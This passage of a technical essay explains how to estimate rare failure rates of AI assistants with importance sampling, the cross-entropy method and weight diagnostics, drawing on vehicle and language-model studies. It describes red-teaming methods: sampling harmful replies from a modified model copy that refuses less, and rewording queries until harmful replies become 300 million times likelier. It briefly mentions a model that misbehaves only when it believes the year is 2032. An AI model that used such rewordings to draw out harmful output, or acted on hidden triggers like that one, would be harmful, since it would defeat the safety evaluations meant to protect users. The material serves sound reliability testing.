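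### Averages that come out too high

In *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) call the earlier result misleading for practitioners because it applies only when the option is chosen in advance and the search stops at a fixed time. They show that two other common practices push the average up.

One is stopping when a failure occurs. If testers run conversations until the first failure and report one divided by the number of conversations, their average estimate for a true rate $\theta$ is

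$$\frac{\theta \ln(1/\theta)}{1-\theta}.$$

For the refund assistant, with its true rate of 1 in 10,000, this is about 9 in 10,000.

The other bias comes from reporting the branch that looks worst. If 100 branches each have a failure rate of 1% and get 100 visits, the worst will typically show about four failures rather than the expected one. A tree search that stops early and reports its worst branch combines all three biases, so its estimate could be too high or too low.

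Statisticians have several corrections, but all have drawbacks. The standard one divides each result by the probability of choosing that branch, as in *Design-based theory for causal inference from adaptive experiments* (2026). This doesn't work with the upper-confidence formula, which always selects the branch with the highest score and gives every other branch a probability of zero. Testers would have to make the selection partly random. Even then, the estimates can be very noisy. When Nie and colleagues tried this kind of weighting, the mean squared error was 2.4 to 4 times that of the uncorrected average. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) adjusts the weights further to reduce the noise and get valid confidence intervals.

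Nie and colleagues also tried drawing two samples at each step, one to guide the search and one for the estimate. This removes the bias but leaves half the data out of the estimate.

### Search first, then estimate

The simplest solution is to finish the search before starting the estimate. The testers use the tree to learn where failures are likely, then write down what they will estimate and how many conversations they will use. They generate those conversations with new seeds and exclude the conversations from the search from the calculation. If the results lead them to search again, they need to generate another new set of conversations afterwards.

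In the refund example, the testers could spend 4,000 conversations on the search and 6,000 on the estimate. Suppose they use the severity scores in the tree to identify the group behind mode B, which is the 1% of customers who demand a refund at least three times. In this group, 0.8% get a false confirmation. The testers can simulate only these customers if the user model sets this behaviour before it writes any messages. They would then expect 48 failures in 6,000 fresh conversations. Multiplying the failure rate in this group by its 1% share of customers gives an estimate of about 8 in 100,000 for mode B, with a relative standard error of 14%. Plain sampling with all 10,000 conversations would find 0.8 mode B failures on average.

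A poor search can waste the testers' budget, but it can't bias this estimate. If the tree had pointed to a harmless group of customers, the fresh conversations would have correctly shown a failure rate near zero for that group. The estimate doesn't cover the other 99% of customers, though, and most mode A failures probably occur among them. To estimate the total failure probability, the testers also have to draw from those customers and weight each conversation correctly.

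## Turning a search into a probability with importance sampling

Suppose the testers' search has found that the refund assistant is unusually likely to fail when the customer demands a refund at least three times or when the refund tool returns an error. Each situation occurs in 1% of conversations, and we assume for simplicity that the two never occur together. Importance sampling lets the testers simulate these situations far more often than they occur under the reference distribution and still estimate the failure probability under that distribution.

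### The estimator and its condition

Let $q(c)$ be the probability of a conversation under the proposal distribution. Multiplying and dividing by $q(c)$ leaves the failure probability unchanged:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \sum_c p(c)\,J(c) = \sum_c q(c)\,\frac{p(c)}{q(c)}\,J(c).$$

The last sum is an average over conversations from the proposal. The testers can therefore draw $n$ conversations from $q$ and calculate

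$$\hat P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(c_i)\,J(c_i), \qquad w(c) = \frac{p(c)}{q(c)}.$$

This estimate is right on average if the proposal meets the *support condition*, which requires $q(c)$ to be above zero for every failing conversation that the reference distribution can produce. If the proposal never produces some kind of failure, the estimate is on average too low by the probability of that kind under the reference distribution. The proposal doesn't need to cover harmless conversations, because they add nothing to the sum.

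In the refund example, the testers have 6,000 conversations left after the search. They give a third to each situation and a third to everything else:

| Situation | Reference share | Proposal share | Weight | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated demands | 1% | 33.3% | 0.03 | 16 |
| Tool error | 1% | 33.3% | 0.03 | 4 |
| Everything else | 98% | 33.3% | 2.94 | 0 |

The 20 failures count as $20 \times 0.03 = 0.6$ of a failure in 6,000 conversations, which matches the true rate of 1 in 10,000. The relative standard error is 22%. Plain sampling would need about 200,000 conversations for the same precision, which is 20 times the testers' whole budget, including the search.

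The testers can't leave out the third group, because they don't know that it contains no failures. If they found a failure there, it would count as much as 98 failures in either of the other groups.

### The ideal proposal and how to approach it

The variance of the estimate depends on the proposal:

$$\text{Var}(\hat P) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_c \frac{p(c)^2 J(c)}{q(c)} - P_{\text{fail}}^2\right).$$

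It drops to zero for

$$q^*(c) = \frac{p(c)\,J(c)}{P_{\text{fail}}}.$$

This ideal proposal produces only failures, in the proportions in which they really occur. Every weight equals $P_{\text{fail}}$, so a single conversation would give the exact answer. Building it requires already knowing $P_{\text{fail}}$, but it is a useful target. A proposal that constantly produces failures is still poor if it gets their proportions wrong. For the refund assistant, the ideal is 80% mode B (the assistant gives in to pressure) and 20% mode A (it hides a tool error). A search that concentrates on mode A because those conversations are individually more likely would therefore make a poor proposal.

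The *cross-entropy method* approaches the ideal step by step. Testers choose a family of proposals $q_\theta$ with adjustable settings $\theta$, and look for the member closest to $q^*$. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

$$\text{KL}(q^* \,\|\, q_\theta) = \text{constant} - \frac{1}{P_{\text{fail}}}\sum_c p(c)\,J(c)\log q_\theta(c).$$

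Neither the constant nor $P_{\text{fail}}$ depends on $\theta$, so the testers only have to make the sum as large as possible. They can estimate it from conversations they have already drawn, which turns the problem into

$$\max_\theta \ \sum_i w(c_i)\,J(c_i)\log q_\theta(c_i).$$

The method fits the proposal distribution to the failures found so far, counting each by its weight. It then samples from the new distribution and repeats.

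If the settings are the shares of the three groups in the refund example, the first update sets them to 80% for repeated demands, 20% for tool errors and 0% for all other conversations. The 0% share violates the support condition if any of those conversations can fail, so the testers should add a defensive mixture.

If the first round contains no failures, testers fit the proposal to the worst few percent of conversations by severity score. They then draw new conversations from it and repeat, raising the severity threshold each round until they reach real failures.

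### Rare crashes on a simulated highway

In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) applied the cross-entropy method to complete driving systems. They simulated the tested car and five others on about two kilometres of Interstate 80 in California, and used recorded traffic to model how the other drivers behave. The proposal could change the cars' starting positions and speeds, as well as 404 numbers that determine the other drivers' habits. They counted an event as dangerous if the time to collision fell below a threshold.

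For a car that steered by lidar (laser distance measurements), they compared the following estimates, given here per million simulations with standard errors:

| Method | Simulations | Strictest threshold | Loosest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling, as a baseline | 1,300,000 | 12.4 ± 3.1 | 1,860 ± 38 |
| Importance sampling | 100,000 | 19.8 ± 8.9 | 1,640 ± 140 |
| Plain sampling | 100,000 | 20.0 ± 14.1 | 1,850 ± 136 |

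Importance sampling was more precise than plain sampling for the rarest event but not for the most common one. The 100,000 simulations don't include the 500,000 used to search for the proposal. With all 600,000, plain sampling would have had a standard error of about 4.5 at the strictest threshold, half that of importance sampling.

O'Kelly and colleagues used this car to tune the method, so some of those simulations were needed only once. For a second car, which drove from camera images, the search took only 20,000 simulations, and the proposal produced up to 18 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. At the strictest threshold for that car, importance sampling would still have been more precise than plain sampling after counting the simulations used in the search.

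The learned proposal also showed how the car gets into dangerous situations. Other vehicles boxed it in, and those behind drove 20% faster. Many of the dangerous events were sideswipes, partly because the researchers measured time to collision from the centre of the car, which makes contact at the side look closer than contact at the front.

### Two thousand times fewer tests

Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) achieved much larger savings in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published in *Nature*. They trained a neural network to decide when one nearby driver should make a dangerous move. At all other times, that driver and everyone else behaved as people do in recorded traffic.

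Let $s_k$ be the traffic situation at step $k$ and $u_k$ the other drivers' moves. The weight of a whole test is

$$w = \prod_k \frac{p(u_k \mid s_k)}{q(u_k \mid s_k)}.$$

The tested car's behaviour cancels out of this formula because the car responds to a given situation in the same way under both distributions, so the testers don't need to know how the car works. Most of the remaining factors are 1, because the other drivers behave normally at most steps.

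On a simulated 400-metre stretch of two-lane highway, the tested car crashed in 3.21 of every 1,000 tests drawn from the proposal. Its crash rate in natural traffic was about 20,000 times lower, at 1.58 in 10 million. After weighting, the importance sampling estimate agreed with the plain sampling estimate to within their precision. To get a 90% confidence interval of plus or minus 30%, plain sampling needed 190 million tests and importance sampling needed about 91,000, or about 2,100 times fewer. The same proposal worked for a second driving system without retraining, and was about 1,000 times faster than plain sampling. Reusing a proposal in this way would be useful to developers who release frequent updates.

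Two differences from the earlier study probably explain most of the gap. The crashes were rarer, which leaves more room to reduce the amount of simulation, and the proposal distribution changed the other drivers' behaviour at the critical moment instead of setting their habits at the start. In a conversation, the equivalent would be to change the customer's behaviour only at the turns where the assistant is close to failing.

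To get enough useful signal for training such a proposal, Feng and colleagues discarded more than 99% of the time steps, keeping only those where a crash was realistically possible. They also found that if the proposal generated its own training data, it produced more and more crashes but underestimated the crash rate. A proposal that misses one type of crash never generates examples of it to learn from. They fixed this by collecting the data with a separate, unchanging policy that made dangerous moves 1% of the time.

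They then put a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million for plain sampling on each. The results show that the method works with a real car. But they simplified the traffic model for these runs, because the realistic one would still have required around 10,000 laps, so the crash rates don't describe realistic traffic.

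### From single tokens to harmful replies

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, ran an early test of importance sampling on language models. They asked how often random text would lead very small models of one to four layers to pick a particular token next. They used about 4.3 billion samples to find tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for plain sampling to be useful. Two versions of importance sampling, which favoured inputs likely to produce the chosen token, gave the best estimates.

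The setting was artificial, since the input tokens were independent of one another and the output was a single token. But Wu and Hilton observed that testers can turn any method of searching for failures into a method of estimating their probability, as long as they can compute the probability ratios. This applies to conversations too, although the search still has to find failures. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that misbehaves only once it believes the year is 2032 and recognises faked evidence of the date. If no test input convinces the model that it is 2032, the importance-sampling estimate is zero.

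Angell and colleagues moved from single tokens to complete replies, estimating the probability that the target model gives a harmful reply to a fixed user query. They sample replies from a modified copy of the target model that refuses less often, then weight each reply by its probability under the target model divided by its probability under the copy.

The copy has to stay close to the target model, because a reply that only the copy would write gets a weight near zero and is wasted. Angell and colleagues therefore adjust three settings:

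- how strongly they modify the copy
- how many tokens the copy writes before the target model takes over, after which the probabilities cancel
- how much of the target model's own probabilities they mix in at each token.

Mixing token by token limits the importance weights less tightly than the defensive mixture described earlier. If the target model's share is a tenth, each token's ratio is at most ten, but the product over a 100-token reply can in principle reach $10^{100}$. Mixing whole replies instead would cap the ratio for the whole reply at ten.

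They chose the settings with the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the queries, then used one proposal per target model for all 313 harmful queries. For five models, estimates from 1,000 replies generally agreed with those from plain sampling with 10,000 replies per query. In tests of flattery and invented facts on harmless queries, about 500 replies were enough. They base their claim of 10 to 20 times fewer samples on these results. The advantage over plain sampling was largest for the rarest behaviours.

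### A tiny probability next to a large one

Because these estimates require less computation, Angell and colleagues could measure the large effect of rewording a query mentioned earlier. They had another language model rewrite each of 309 queries 25 times. For one query, the model Phi-4 had an estimated probability of a harmful reply of $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$, or 5 in a trillion. For the rewording of that query most likely to produce a harmful reply, the estimate was 1.5 in 1,000, which is 300 million times higher.

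The high estimates are easy to check. Angell and colleagues drew 200 replies to each of the worst rewordings, and the share of harmful replies was in line with the estimates. In a sample of 100 queries, 5% of the originals and 31% of the worst rewordings got at least one harmful answer from Phi-4 in 100 tries.

The high estimate also matters much more for a claim about users. If people use the 25 rewordings equally often, the worst one alone brings the average probability of failure to at least 6 in 100,000, whether the original wording fails 5 times in a trillion or never. Testers who estimate the risk of a single wording very precisely may therefore learn almost nothing about the risk across wordings.

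### Learning which inputs fail

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the target model fixed and changes the inputs. "Five nines" means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. The paper varies the names and numbers in nine school maths problems to get about 100,000 versions of each. The reference distribution makes all versions equally likely, and a failure is a wrong answer.

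Failures depended heavily on particular values. On a problem asking how many of a juggler's balls were blue, 82% of the model gpt-oss-20b's errors occurred when the fraction was 2/7. The cross-entropy method learns to pick such values more often. It treats each name or number separately, so the probability of an input is easy to calculate. A defensive mixture limits the importance weights.

The weights depend only on the probabilities the testers assign to their own inputs, because the target model's probabilities cancel out, as the tested car's behaviour does in the study by Feng and colleagues. Kim and colleagues could therefore test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a closed model, without seeing its token probabilities.

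The largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini on a problem about harvesting fruit. Leaving aside that model and problem, no saving exceeded a factor of 17, many were below 3, and in a few cases importance sampling was slightly worse than plain sampling. These figures account for the search itself, but they come from the best combinations of sample sizes, which testers would not know in advance.

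The savings also depend on majority voting. Kim and colleagues had the models answer each question several times and counted only the most common answer. Voting removes random slips and leaves the errors that a particular input reliably causes. On the fruit problem, the saving was a factor of 156 with 16 answers per question, but at most 1.3 with four. Customers of a refund assistant get a single reply, so its random slips count as failures, and I expect smaller savings there.

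### Where anyone has checked the answers

An importance-sampling estimate is most convincing when plain sampling gives the same answer. The studies differ a lot in how rare an event they could check:

| Study | Rarest event checked | Direct count used for the check |
|---|---|---|
| O'Kelly and colleagues | about 1 in 80,000 | 1.3 million simulations |
| Feng and colleagues | about 1 in 6 million | 234 million simulations |
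| Wu and Hilton | about 1 in a billion | 4.3 billion samples |
| Angell and colleagues | about 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 replies per query |
| Kim and colleagues | about 1 in 6,000 | 1 billion draws from stored answers |

The two studies of full language-model answers could check only fairly common failures, and both left out cases where they had counted none. When Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with brute force, they excluded every query that produced no harmful reply in 10,000 tries. Based on their repeated-sampling results, that is about 26% of the queries for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. Kim and colleagues dropped nine of their 27 combinations of model and problem because they saw no failures. The lowest failure rate they estimated was 17 in 100,000, which is higher than the rate in their title.

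These exclusions are reasonable, since a count of zero gives very little to compare with. But they limit the checks to failures that plain sampling could find, and the method is most useful for failures too rare for plain sampling to find.

Even among the remaining queries, the comparison is weak at the lowest failure rates. A brute-force estimate of 1 in 10,000 rests on a single harmful reply. A query with a true rate of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of being included, and when it is, the brute-force estimate is at least ten times too high.

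The estimate of 5 in a trillion has no such check. Plain sampling would need about 200 billion replies to produce one harmful reply on average, which is 20 million times the brute-force budget. The estimate may be right, but it depends on the copy producing every important kind of harmful reply often enough, and 10,000 replies from the target model can't show whether the copy does.

### Weights for a whole conversation

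Angell and colleagues also give a formula for conversations, though they have not tested it. As before, $u_t$ is the user's message at turn $t$, $r_t$ is the reply, and $h_t$ is everything before that turn. The user's messages come from the unchanged user model, and the replies come from a modified model $q_{\text{target}}$. For a conversation of $T$ turns,

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p_{\text{target}}(r_t \mid h_t, u_t)}{q_{\text{target}}(r_t \mid h_t, u_t)}\right) J(c)\right].$$

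The user model is missing from the weight because it appears in both probabilities:

$$\frac{p(c)}{q(c)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p_{\text{user}}(u_t \mid h_t)\;p_{\text{target}}(r_t \mid h_t, u_t)}{p_{\text{user}}(u_t \mid h_t)\;q_{\text{target}}(r_t \mid h_t, u_t)}.$$

The simulated customer often says different things under the proposal because it gets different replies. But for any given history, the probability of its next message is the same in the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Testers don't need to know that probability, so the user model can be closed. The probabilities of tool results cancel for the same reason if the tools are unchanged.

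This formula is not enough for the refund test, where the testers also want more persistent customers. If the proposal uses a different user model $q_{\text{user}}$ as well, nothing cancels:

$$w(c) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p_{\text{user}}(u_t \mid h_t)}{q_{\text{user}}(u_t \mid h_t)} \cdot \frac{p_{\text{target}}(r_t \mid h_t, u_t)}{q_{\text{target}}(r_t \mid h_t, u_t)}.$$

Changing the tools' behaviour adds a third ratio at each tool call. More ratios tend to make the weights vary more, so testers should change only what they need to.

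If testers change only the customer, the target model's ratios are all 1, and the weight has the same form as in the driving study by Feng and colleagues. A user model trained to provoke failures, like the one in *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, could serve as $q_{\text{user}}$. Testers could then use its high success rate as the starting point for estimating the probability of failure, provided they can calculate how likely the ordinary user model is to write the same messages.

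Testers can avoid even that calculation if the user model first picks a type of customer $z$ and then writes messages to match. They change how often each type occurs and leave everything after that alone. Counting the type as part of the simulated conversation, the weight is

$$w(z, c) = \frac{p(z)\prod_t p_{\text{user}}(u_t \mid h_t, z)\,p_{\text{target}}(r_t \mid h_t, u_t)}{q(z)\prod_t p_{\text{user}}(u_t \mid h_t, z)\,p_{\text{target}}(r_t \mid h_t, u_t)} = \frac{p(z)}{q(z)}.$$

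This is where the weight of 0.03 for repeated demands came from. It stays at 0.03 however long the conversation is.

### What an outside tester can do

The access that testers need depends on what the proposal changes:

| What the proposal changes | What the weights require | Access to the target model |
|---|---|---|
| Type of customer, tool errors or values in a template | Probabilities that the testers set themselves | Ordinary use |
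| Wording of the customer's messages | Token probabilities from both user models | Ordinary use |
| The target model's replies, using a different prompt or model | The probability of each reply under the target model and the proposal | Token probabilities for text the testers supply |
| The target model's internal activations | The same | The model's weights |

Angell and colleagues need access to the target model's weights because they modify its internals. They suggest that future proposal distributions might need only token probabilities and the ability to start a reply with chosen text.

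Token probabilities also have to match the system that customers use. Many systems adjust the probabilities before picking a token, for example by ruling out unlikely tokens, and the weights are wrong if testers ignore this. If the model reasons before it answers, the ratio has to include both the reasoning and the answer, so a provider that hides the reasoning has to supply its probability.

An outside tester with only ordinary access can still use the first two rows. That is enough for the refund example, where the testers control both the simulated customers and the simulated tool. But they can't raise the rate of failures that come from the target model's own randomness. Even among the most persistent customers, the assistant gives in to only 0.8%. If it gave in to one in a million of them, the testers would need about a million conversations per failure, and only someone with deeper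 access could reduce that number by changing the replies.

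## How an importance-sampling estimate goes wrong

An importance-sampling estimate is right on average, but almost every individual estimate can still be far too low. Suppose the testers' search for refund failures turned up only mode A (the assistant hides a tool error). They build a proposal distribution that produces mode A in 20% of conversations and mode B (the assistant gives in to pressure) in one in 10 million. In 10,000 conversations, they get about 2,000 mode A failures, each with a weight of 0.0001, and no mode B failures. Their estimate is 2 in 100,000, with a relative standard error of 2%, but the true rate is 1 in 10,000, five times the estimate.

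If 1,000 teams ran this test, about 999 would get that answer. One team would see a single mode B failure with a weight of 800 and estimate about 8%. The average over all the teams would be 1 in 10,000, in line with the theory, but no team's estimate would be close to it.

An estimate can be too low even when the proposal covers every failure mode, if the importance weights vary too much. Statisticians call this *weight degeneracy*, and estimates for long conversations are especially prone to it.

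### Small differences multiply

If the proposal changes the target model's replies, a conversation's weight is the product of one factor per token the target model writes. A factor of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens gives a weight of about 21,000, and a factor of 0.99 gives about 0.00004. Real factors are sometimes above 1 and sometimes below, but the weights can still differ by many orders of magnitude. One or two conversations may then account for nearly the whole estimate.

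Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, worked out how many draws testers need. Let $q^*$ be the distribution of real failures, which is the reference distribution restricted to conversations that fail. Its divergence from the proposal $q$ is

$$D = \sum_c q^*(c) \log \frac{q^*(c)}{q(c)},$$

and an accurate estimate takes roughly $e^D$ draws. The result applies when the log-weights of real failures cluster around their mean. With far fewer draws, the estimate is almost certain to be too low. The failures that contribute most to the true probability have large weights, and a small sample probably contains none of them.

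In the refund example, $e^D$ is 10,000 for plain sampling and 300 for the earlier proposal that simulated repeated demands, tool errors and everything else equally often. Both figures are the number of conversations per failure, so they are only a minimum.

For a conversation in which the target model writes 1,000 tokens, the number of draws depends heavily on the average divergence per token:

| Divergence per token | Total divergence | Draws needed |
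|---|---|---|
| 0.005 nats | 5 nats | about 150 |
| 0.01 nats | 10 nats | about 22,000 |
| 0.02 nats | 20 nats | about 500 million |

A divergence of 0.01 nats is tiny, equal to that between a fair coin and one that lands heads 57% of the time, and 0.02 nats corresponds to 60%. But at 0.01 nats per token, importance sampling from the proposal already takes more draws than plain sampling does for the refund assistant.

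### Keeping the weights under control

The most effective remedy is to modify the assistant at fewer tokens. The total divergence is a sum over tokens, and most tokens have no bearing on whether the assistant invents a refund. At those tokens, real failures look like any other conversation, so modifying the assistant there raises their contribution to the divergence from zero for no benefit.

For mode B, the testers could use the normal assistant until the customer's third demand and a modified one for the next reply only. If that reply has 100 tokens, an unnecessary 0.02 nats per token multiplies the number of draws by about 7. Over all 1,000 tokens, it would multiply the number by 500 million. Angell and colleagues apply the same idea within a single reply by handing over to the target model after the first few tokens.

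Another remedy is to resample between turns. Testers run many conversations side by side, and after each turn they copy those with large weights, drop those with small weights, and give the remaining conversations equal weights. This keeps any one conversation from dominating, but resampling by weight alone can fill the sample with ordinary conversations, because a large weight partway through usually means that the conversation is more ordinary than the proposal was designed to produce. To avoid this, testers also have to favour conversations with high severity scores and correct for doing so. Copies also share their opening turns, so 1,000 conversations at turn 8 may descend from only a handful of openings.

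Testers can also clip the weights, which means replacing every weight above a cap $C$ with $C$. Clipping makes the estimates more stable but lowers them on average by

$$\sum_{c \in F} \max\bigl(p(c) - C\,q(c),\, 0\bigr).$$

In the opening example, a cap of 10 would reduce the weight of a mode B failure from 800 to 10. The average estimate would be 2.1 in 100,000 instead of the true 10 in 100,000, and running more conversations would not correct the error. Since clipping can only lower an estimate, a clipped estimate can support a lower bound on the risk but not an upper bound.

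### A failure mode the proposal misses

None of these remedies would have helped the testers in the opening example, whose 2,000 failures all had the same weight. Their standard error was small because it measures the variation among the conversations they drew, and none of those conversations contained a mode B failure.

Arief, Huang and colleagues analysed this problem for tests of autonomous vehicles in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020). Their simplest example uses a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, with one failure region at each end. If the system fails when the number is above 4 or below −3.6, the failure probability is about 19 in 100,000, and the lower region accounts for five sixths of it.

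If a search finds only the upper region, testers might centre their proposal on 4. That proposal would produce a number below −3.6 about once in 70 trillion draws. Almost every run would give an estimate near 3 in 100,000 with a small standard error. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) points out that the results look just as they would if the set of failures were smaller.

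In an experiment with two failure regions in two dimensions, the cross-entropy method with a single bell curve as its proposal found only one region. Its estimates were consistently about 50% too low, even though the relative error calculated from the samples was usually below 5%. With two bell curves, the method performed well. Adaptive multilevel splitting, a staged method, gave estimates 30% to 40% too low.

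The formula $e^D$ can also underestimate the number of draws needed when the proposal misses a mode. For the opening example it gives about 330,000 draws, although mode B appears only once in 10 million. The log-weights form two widely separated clusters, so their mean describes neither. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition that handles this case. For a real failure picked at random, the weight divided by the failure probability must almost always be much smaller than the number of draws. For mode B, which makes up 80% of real failures, this ratio is 8 million.

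If the draws from the proposal miss every failure mode, the estimate is exactly zero. Beh and colleagues give the probability of a zero estimate as $(1-h)^n$, where $h$ is the proposal's failure rate and $n$ is the number of draws. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, importance sampling over the input text often gave zero for the rarest outputs of small language models, although direct counts had shown that these outputs occur. Angell and colleagues also report an estimate of zero for one harmful query to Qwen2.5-7B, but an estimate of 14% for the worst rewording of that query.

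A tiny positive estimate, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on the same query, is easier to believe than an estimate of zero, but it can be too low if the proposal missed a more common kind of harmful reply.

### What a defensive mixture adds

Now suppose the testers draw 10% of their conversations from the reference distribution. About 1,000 of the 10,000 conversations are then ordinary, and mode B appears in about 8% of runs. In the other 92%, the estimate is still about 2 in 100,000. When one mode B failure does appear, its weight is about 10 instead of 800, and it raises the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, ten times the true rate.

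The mixture makes the worst error much smaller, but the typical estimate is as wrong as before. A defensive mixture is a slow way to discover unknown failure modes. For a 95% chance of seeing mode B, the testers would need about 370,000 conversations from the mixture, compared with 37,000 from plain sampling.

However, the ordinary conversations limit how much the proposal can have missed. If none of the 1,000 contains an unfamiliar failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the combined rate of unfamiliar failures. This bound is 30 times the assistant's true failure rate and ten times the bound from 10,000 ordinary conversations without a failure.

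A larger defensive share tightens this bound but leaves fewer draws from the proposal. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (2014) explains that a defensive mixture may be much noisier than a good proposal alone. The loss is often small in practice. Kim and colleagues tested shares of 10%, 30% and 50% on school maths problems, and most of the savings changed little. The largest saving, a factor of 156 at a share of 10%, fell to 85 at 30% and 83 at 50%.

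### A conservative bound for vehicles

Arief and colleagues propose a method called Deep-PrAE that produces an upper bound instead of an estimate. It relies on a property called *orthogonal monotonicity*: if some set of conditions causes a crash, any set that is at least as extreme in every respect also causes one. Suppose the conditions are how hard the vehicle ahead brakes and how wet the road is. If the tested car stays safe at one combination, it must also be safe whenever the braking is gentler and the road is drier. The method has five steps:

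1. Simulate a batch of conditions, using any search method, and record which ones cause a crash.
2. For each safe result, mark all milder conditions as safe too. Treat everything else as a possible crash. This region must contain every real crash.
3. Train a neural network to draw a simpler boundary, then shift the boundary until the network marks as safe only conditions that step 2 marked as safe.
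4. Find the most likely point in each part of the possible-crash region, and build a proposal that covers all these points.
5. Use importance sampling to estimate the probability of the whole region.

Apart from sampling error, the estimate can't be too low, because the region includes every crash. It will usually be too high, because the region also includes safe conditions that nobody simulated. A poorly trained network makes this upper bound looser but still valid.

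In the two-dimensional experiment, the bounds always contained the true probability. Arief and colleagues then simulated a car following another vehicle for 60 seconds, with 15 random changes in the lead vehicle's acceleration. They estimate that about 1,000 simulations, or 400 seconds of computing, would be enough to check whether the crash rate is below 1 in 100 million. Plain sampling would take 3.7 months. But they describe this scenario as only close to orthogonally monotone, so the guarantee does not strictly apply.

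### Whether the assumptions could hold for text

Deep-PrAE assumes that testers know the input distribution and can change it. This assumption is realistic for a simulated customer whose probabilities the testers set or can read, but not for real customers.

The method also needs numerical inputs drawn from a normal distribution or another distribution without heavy tails. Words don't meet this requirement, but the coordinates of a prompt generator, such as the one Eshra and colleagues use, could meet it.

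Monotonicity is much harder to justify, because there is no reason to expect a failing prompt to keep failing as it moves further along a prompt generator's coordinates. The errors Kim and colleagues found seem to depend on particular values rather than on how extreme they are. On one problem, 81% of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's errors occurred when an area was 35, and the model repeatedly got $35 \times 43$ wrong. A correct answer for one number is therefore little evidence of a correct answer for a smaller one.

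The property is more plausible for a few features that have a natural order, such as how many times a customer demands a refund. An assistant that gives in after three demands may well give in after four. But the property could fail even for this feature if the assistant passes customers to a human after the fifth demand.

Randomness causes a further problem because Deep-PrAE treats each set of conditions as either safe or unsafe, while the refund assistant gives in to only 0.8% of its most persistent customers. One safe conversation with five demands does not show that five demands, or even four, are always safe. The testers could instead count five demands as safe if the failure rate is below some limit, but checking each number of demands this way would take hundreds or thousands of conversations.

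Arief and colleagues suggest that testers could learn to translate other problems into a space where monotonicity holds. Nobody seems to have done this for conversations, so their upper bound does not yet apply to language models, though their warning about underestimates does.

### Which checks catch which problem

| Check | Can it detect degenerate weights? | Can it detect a missed failure mode? |
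|---|---|---|
| Standard error | Not reliably | No |
| Effective sample size | Often | No |
| Share of the largest weight | Usually | No |
| Repeated runs with one proposal | Usually | Rarely |
| Independent proposals | Usually | Yes, unless they all miss it |
| Planted failures | Yes, in similar conversations | Only if the planted failures resemble it |

Chatterjee and Diaconis show why a small standard error is weak evidence that an estimate is accurate. They simulated sets of 100 flips of a fair coin and reweighted them to represent a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The quantity they estimated had a true value of 1. Most of that value comes from sets with about 70 heads, but the highest number of heads in 100 sets is usually about 62, so early estimates are far too low. The calculated standard error stayed fairly small from one set to a million, so it was not useful for judging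 when the estimate had become accurate.

The *effective sample size* describes how many equally weighted failures would carry as much information as the ones in the sample:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i J_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \left(w_i J_i\right)^2},$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of conversation $i$ and $J_i$ is 1 if it fails and 0 otherwise. If one failure has a weight of 100 and 99 others have a weight of 0.1, the effective sample size is only 1.2. A low value is a clear warning, but a high one can be misleading if the conversations with the largest weights haven't appeared yet.

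Chatterjee and Diaconis recommend dividing the largest weight by the sum of all the weights and averaging this share over repeated simulations. They suggest considering the sample large enough when the average is below a threshold such as 1%. In the coin example, this check correctly showed that the small samples were inadequate. But they give a counterexample in which a single outcome has half the probability under the target distribution, and the proposal almost never draws it. Until that outcome appears, all the weights are equal and the check does not detect the problem.

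The refund testers are in the same position. Their 2,000 mode A failures have an effective sample size of 2,000, and the largest weight is 0.05% of the total, so both checks look excellent. They could also check whether the average weight across all conversations, including harmless ones, is 1, as it should be. But mode B makes up only 0.008% of the reference distribution, so missing it would lower the average only to 0.99992.

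Repeating the test is a good way to detect degenerate weights, because estimates that depend on one or two conversations vary widely between runs. An estimate that keeps rising as the sample grows is another warning sign. But runs that all miss the same mode agree closely with each other. If the refund testers repeated their test 100 times with the same proposal, there would be a 90% chance that mode B never appeared. Repeated runs are more informative when testers can compare them with a direct count, as Kim and colleagues could, but testers have no such count for the rarest failures.

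A second proposal, built from a separate search, is a better test for missed modes. Suppose another team starts from customer complaints instead of tool errors, and builds a proposal that produces mode B in 20% of conversations and almost never produces mode A. Its estimate would be 8 in 100,000, while the first team's was 2 in 100,000. That disagreement would show that at least one proposal had missed a mode.

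The teams could then draw 5,000 conversations from each proposal and calculate every weight from the combined distribution. They would get the correct rate of 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of 2.4%. Vehicle testers already combine proposals. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) adds a statistical correction that nearly removes the influence of proposals that perform badly. But agreement between proposals is weaker evidence if they share a user model or a severity score, because both searches may then miss the same failures.

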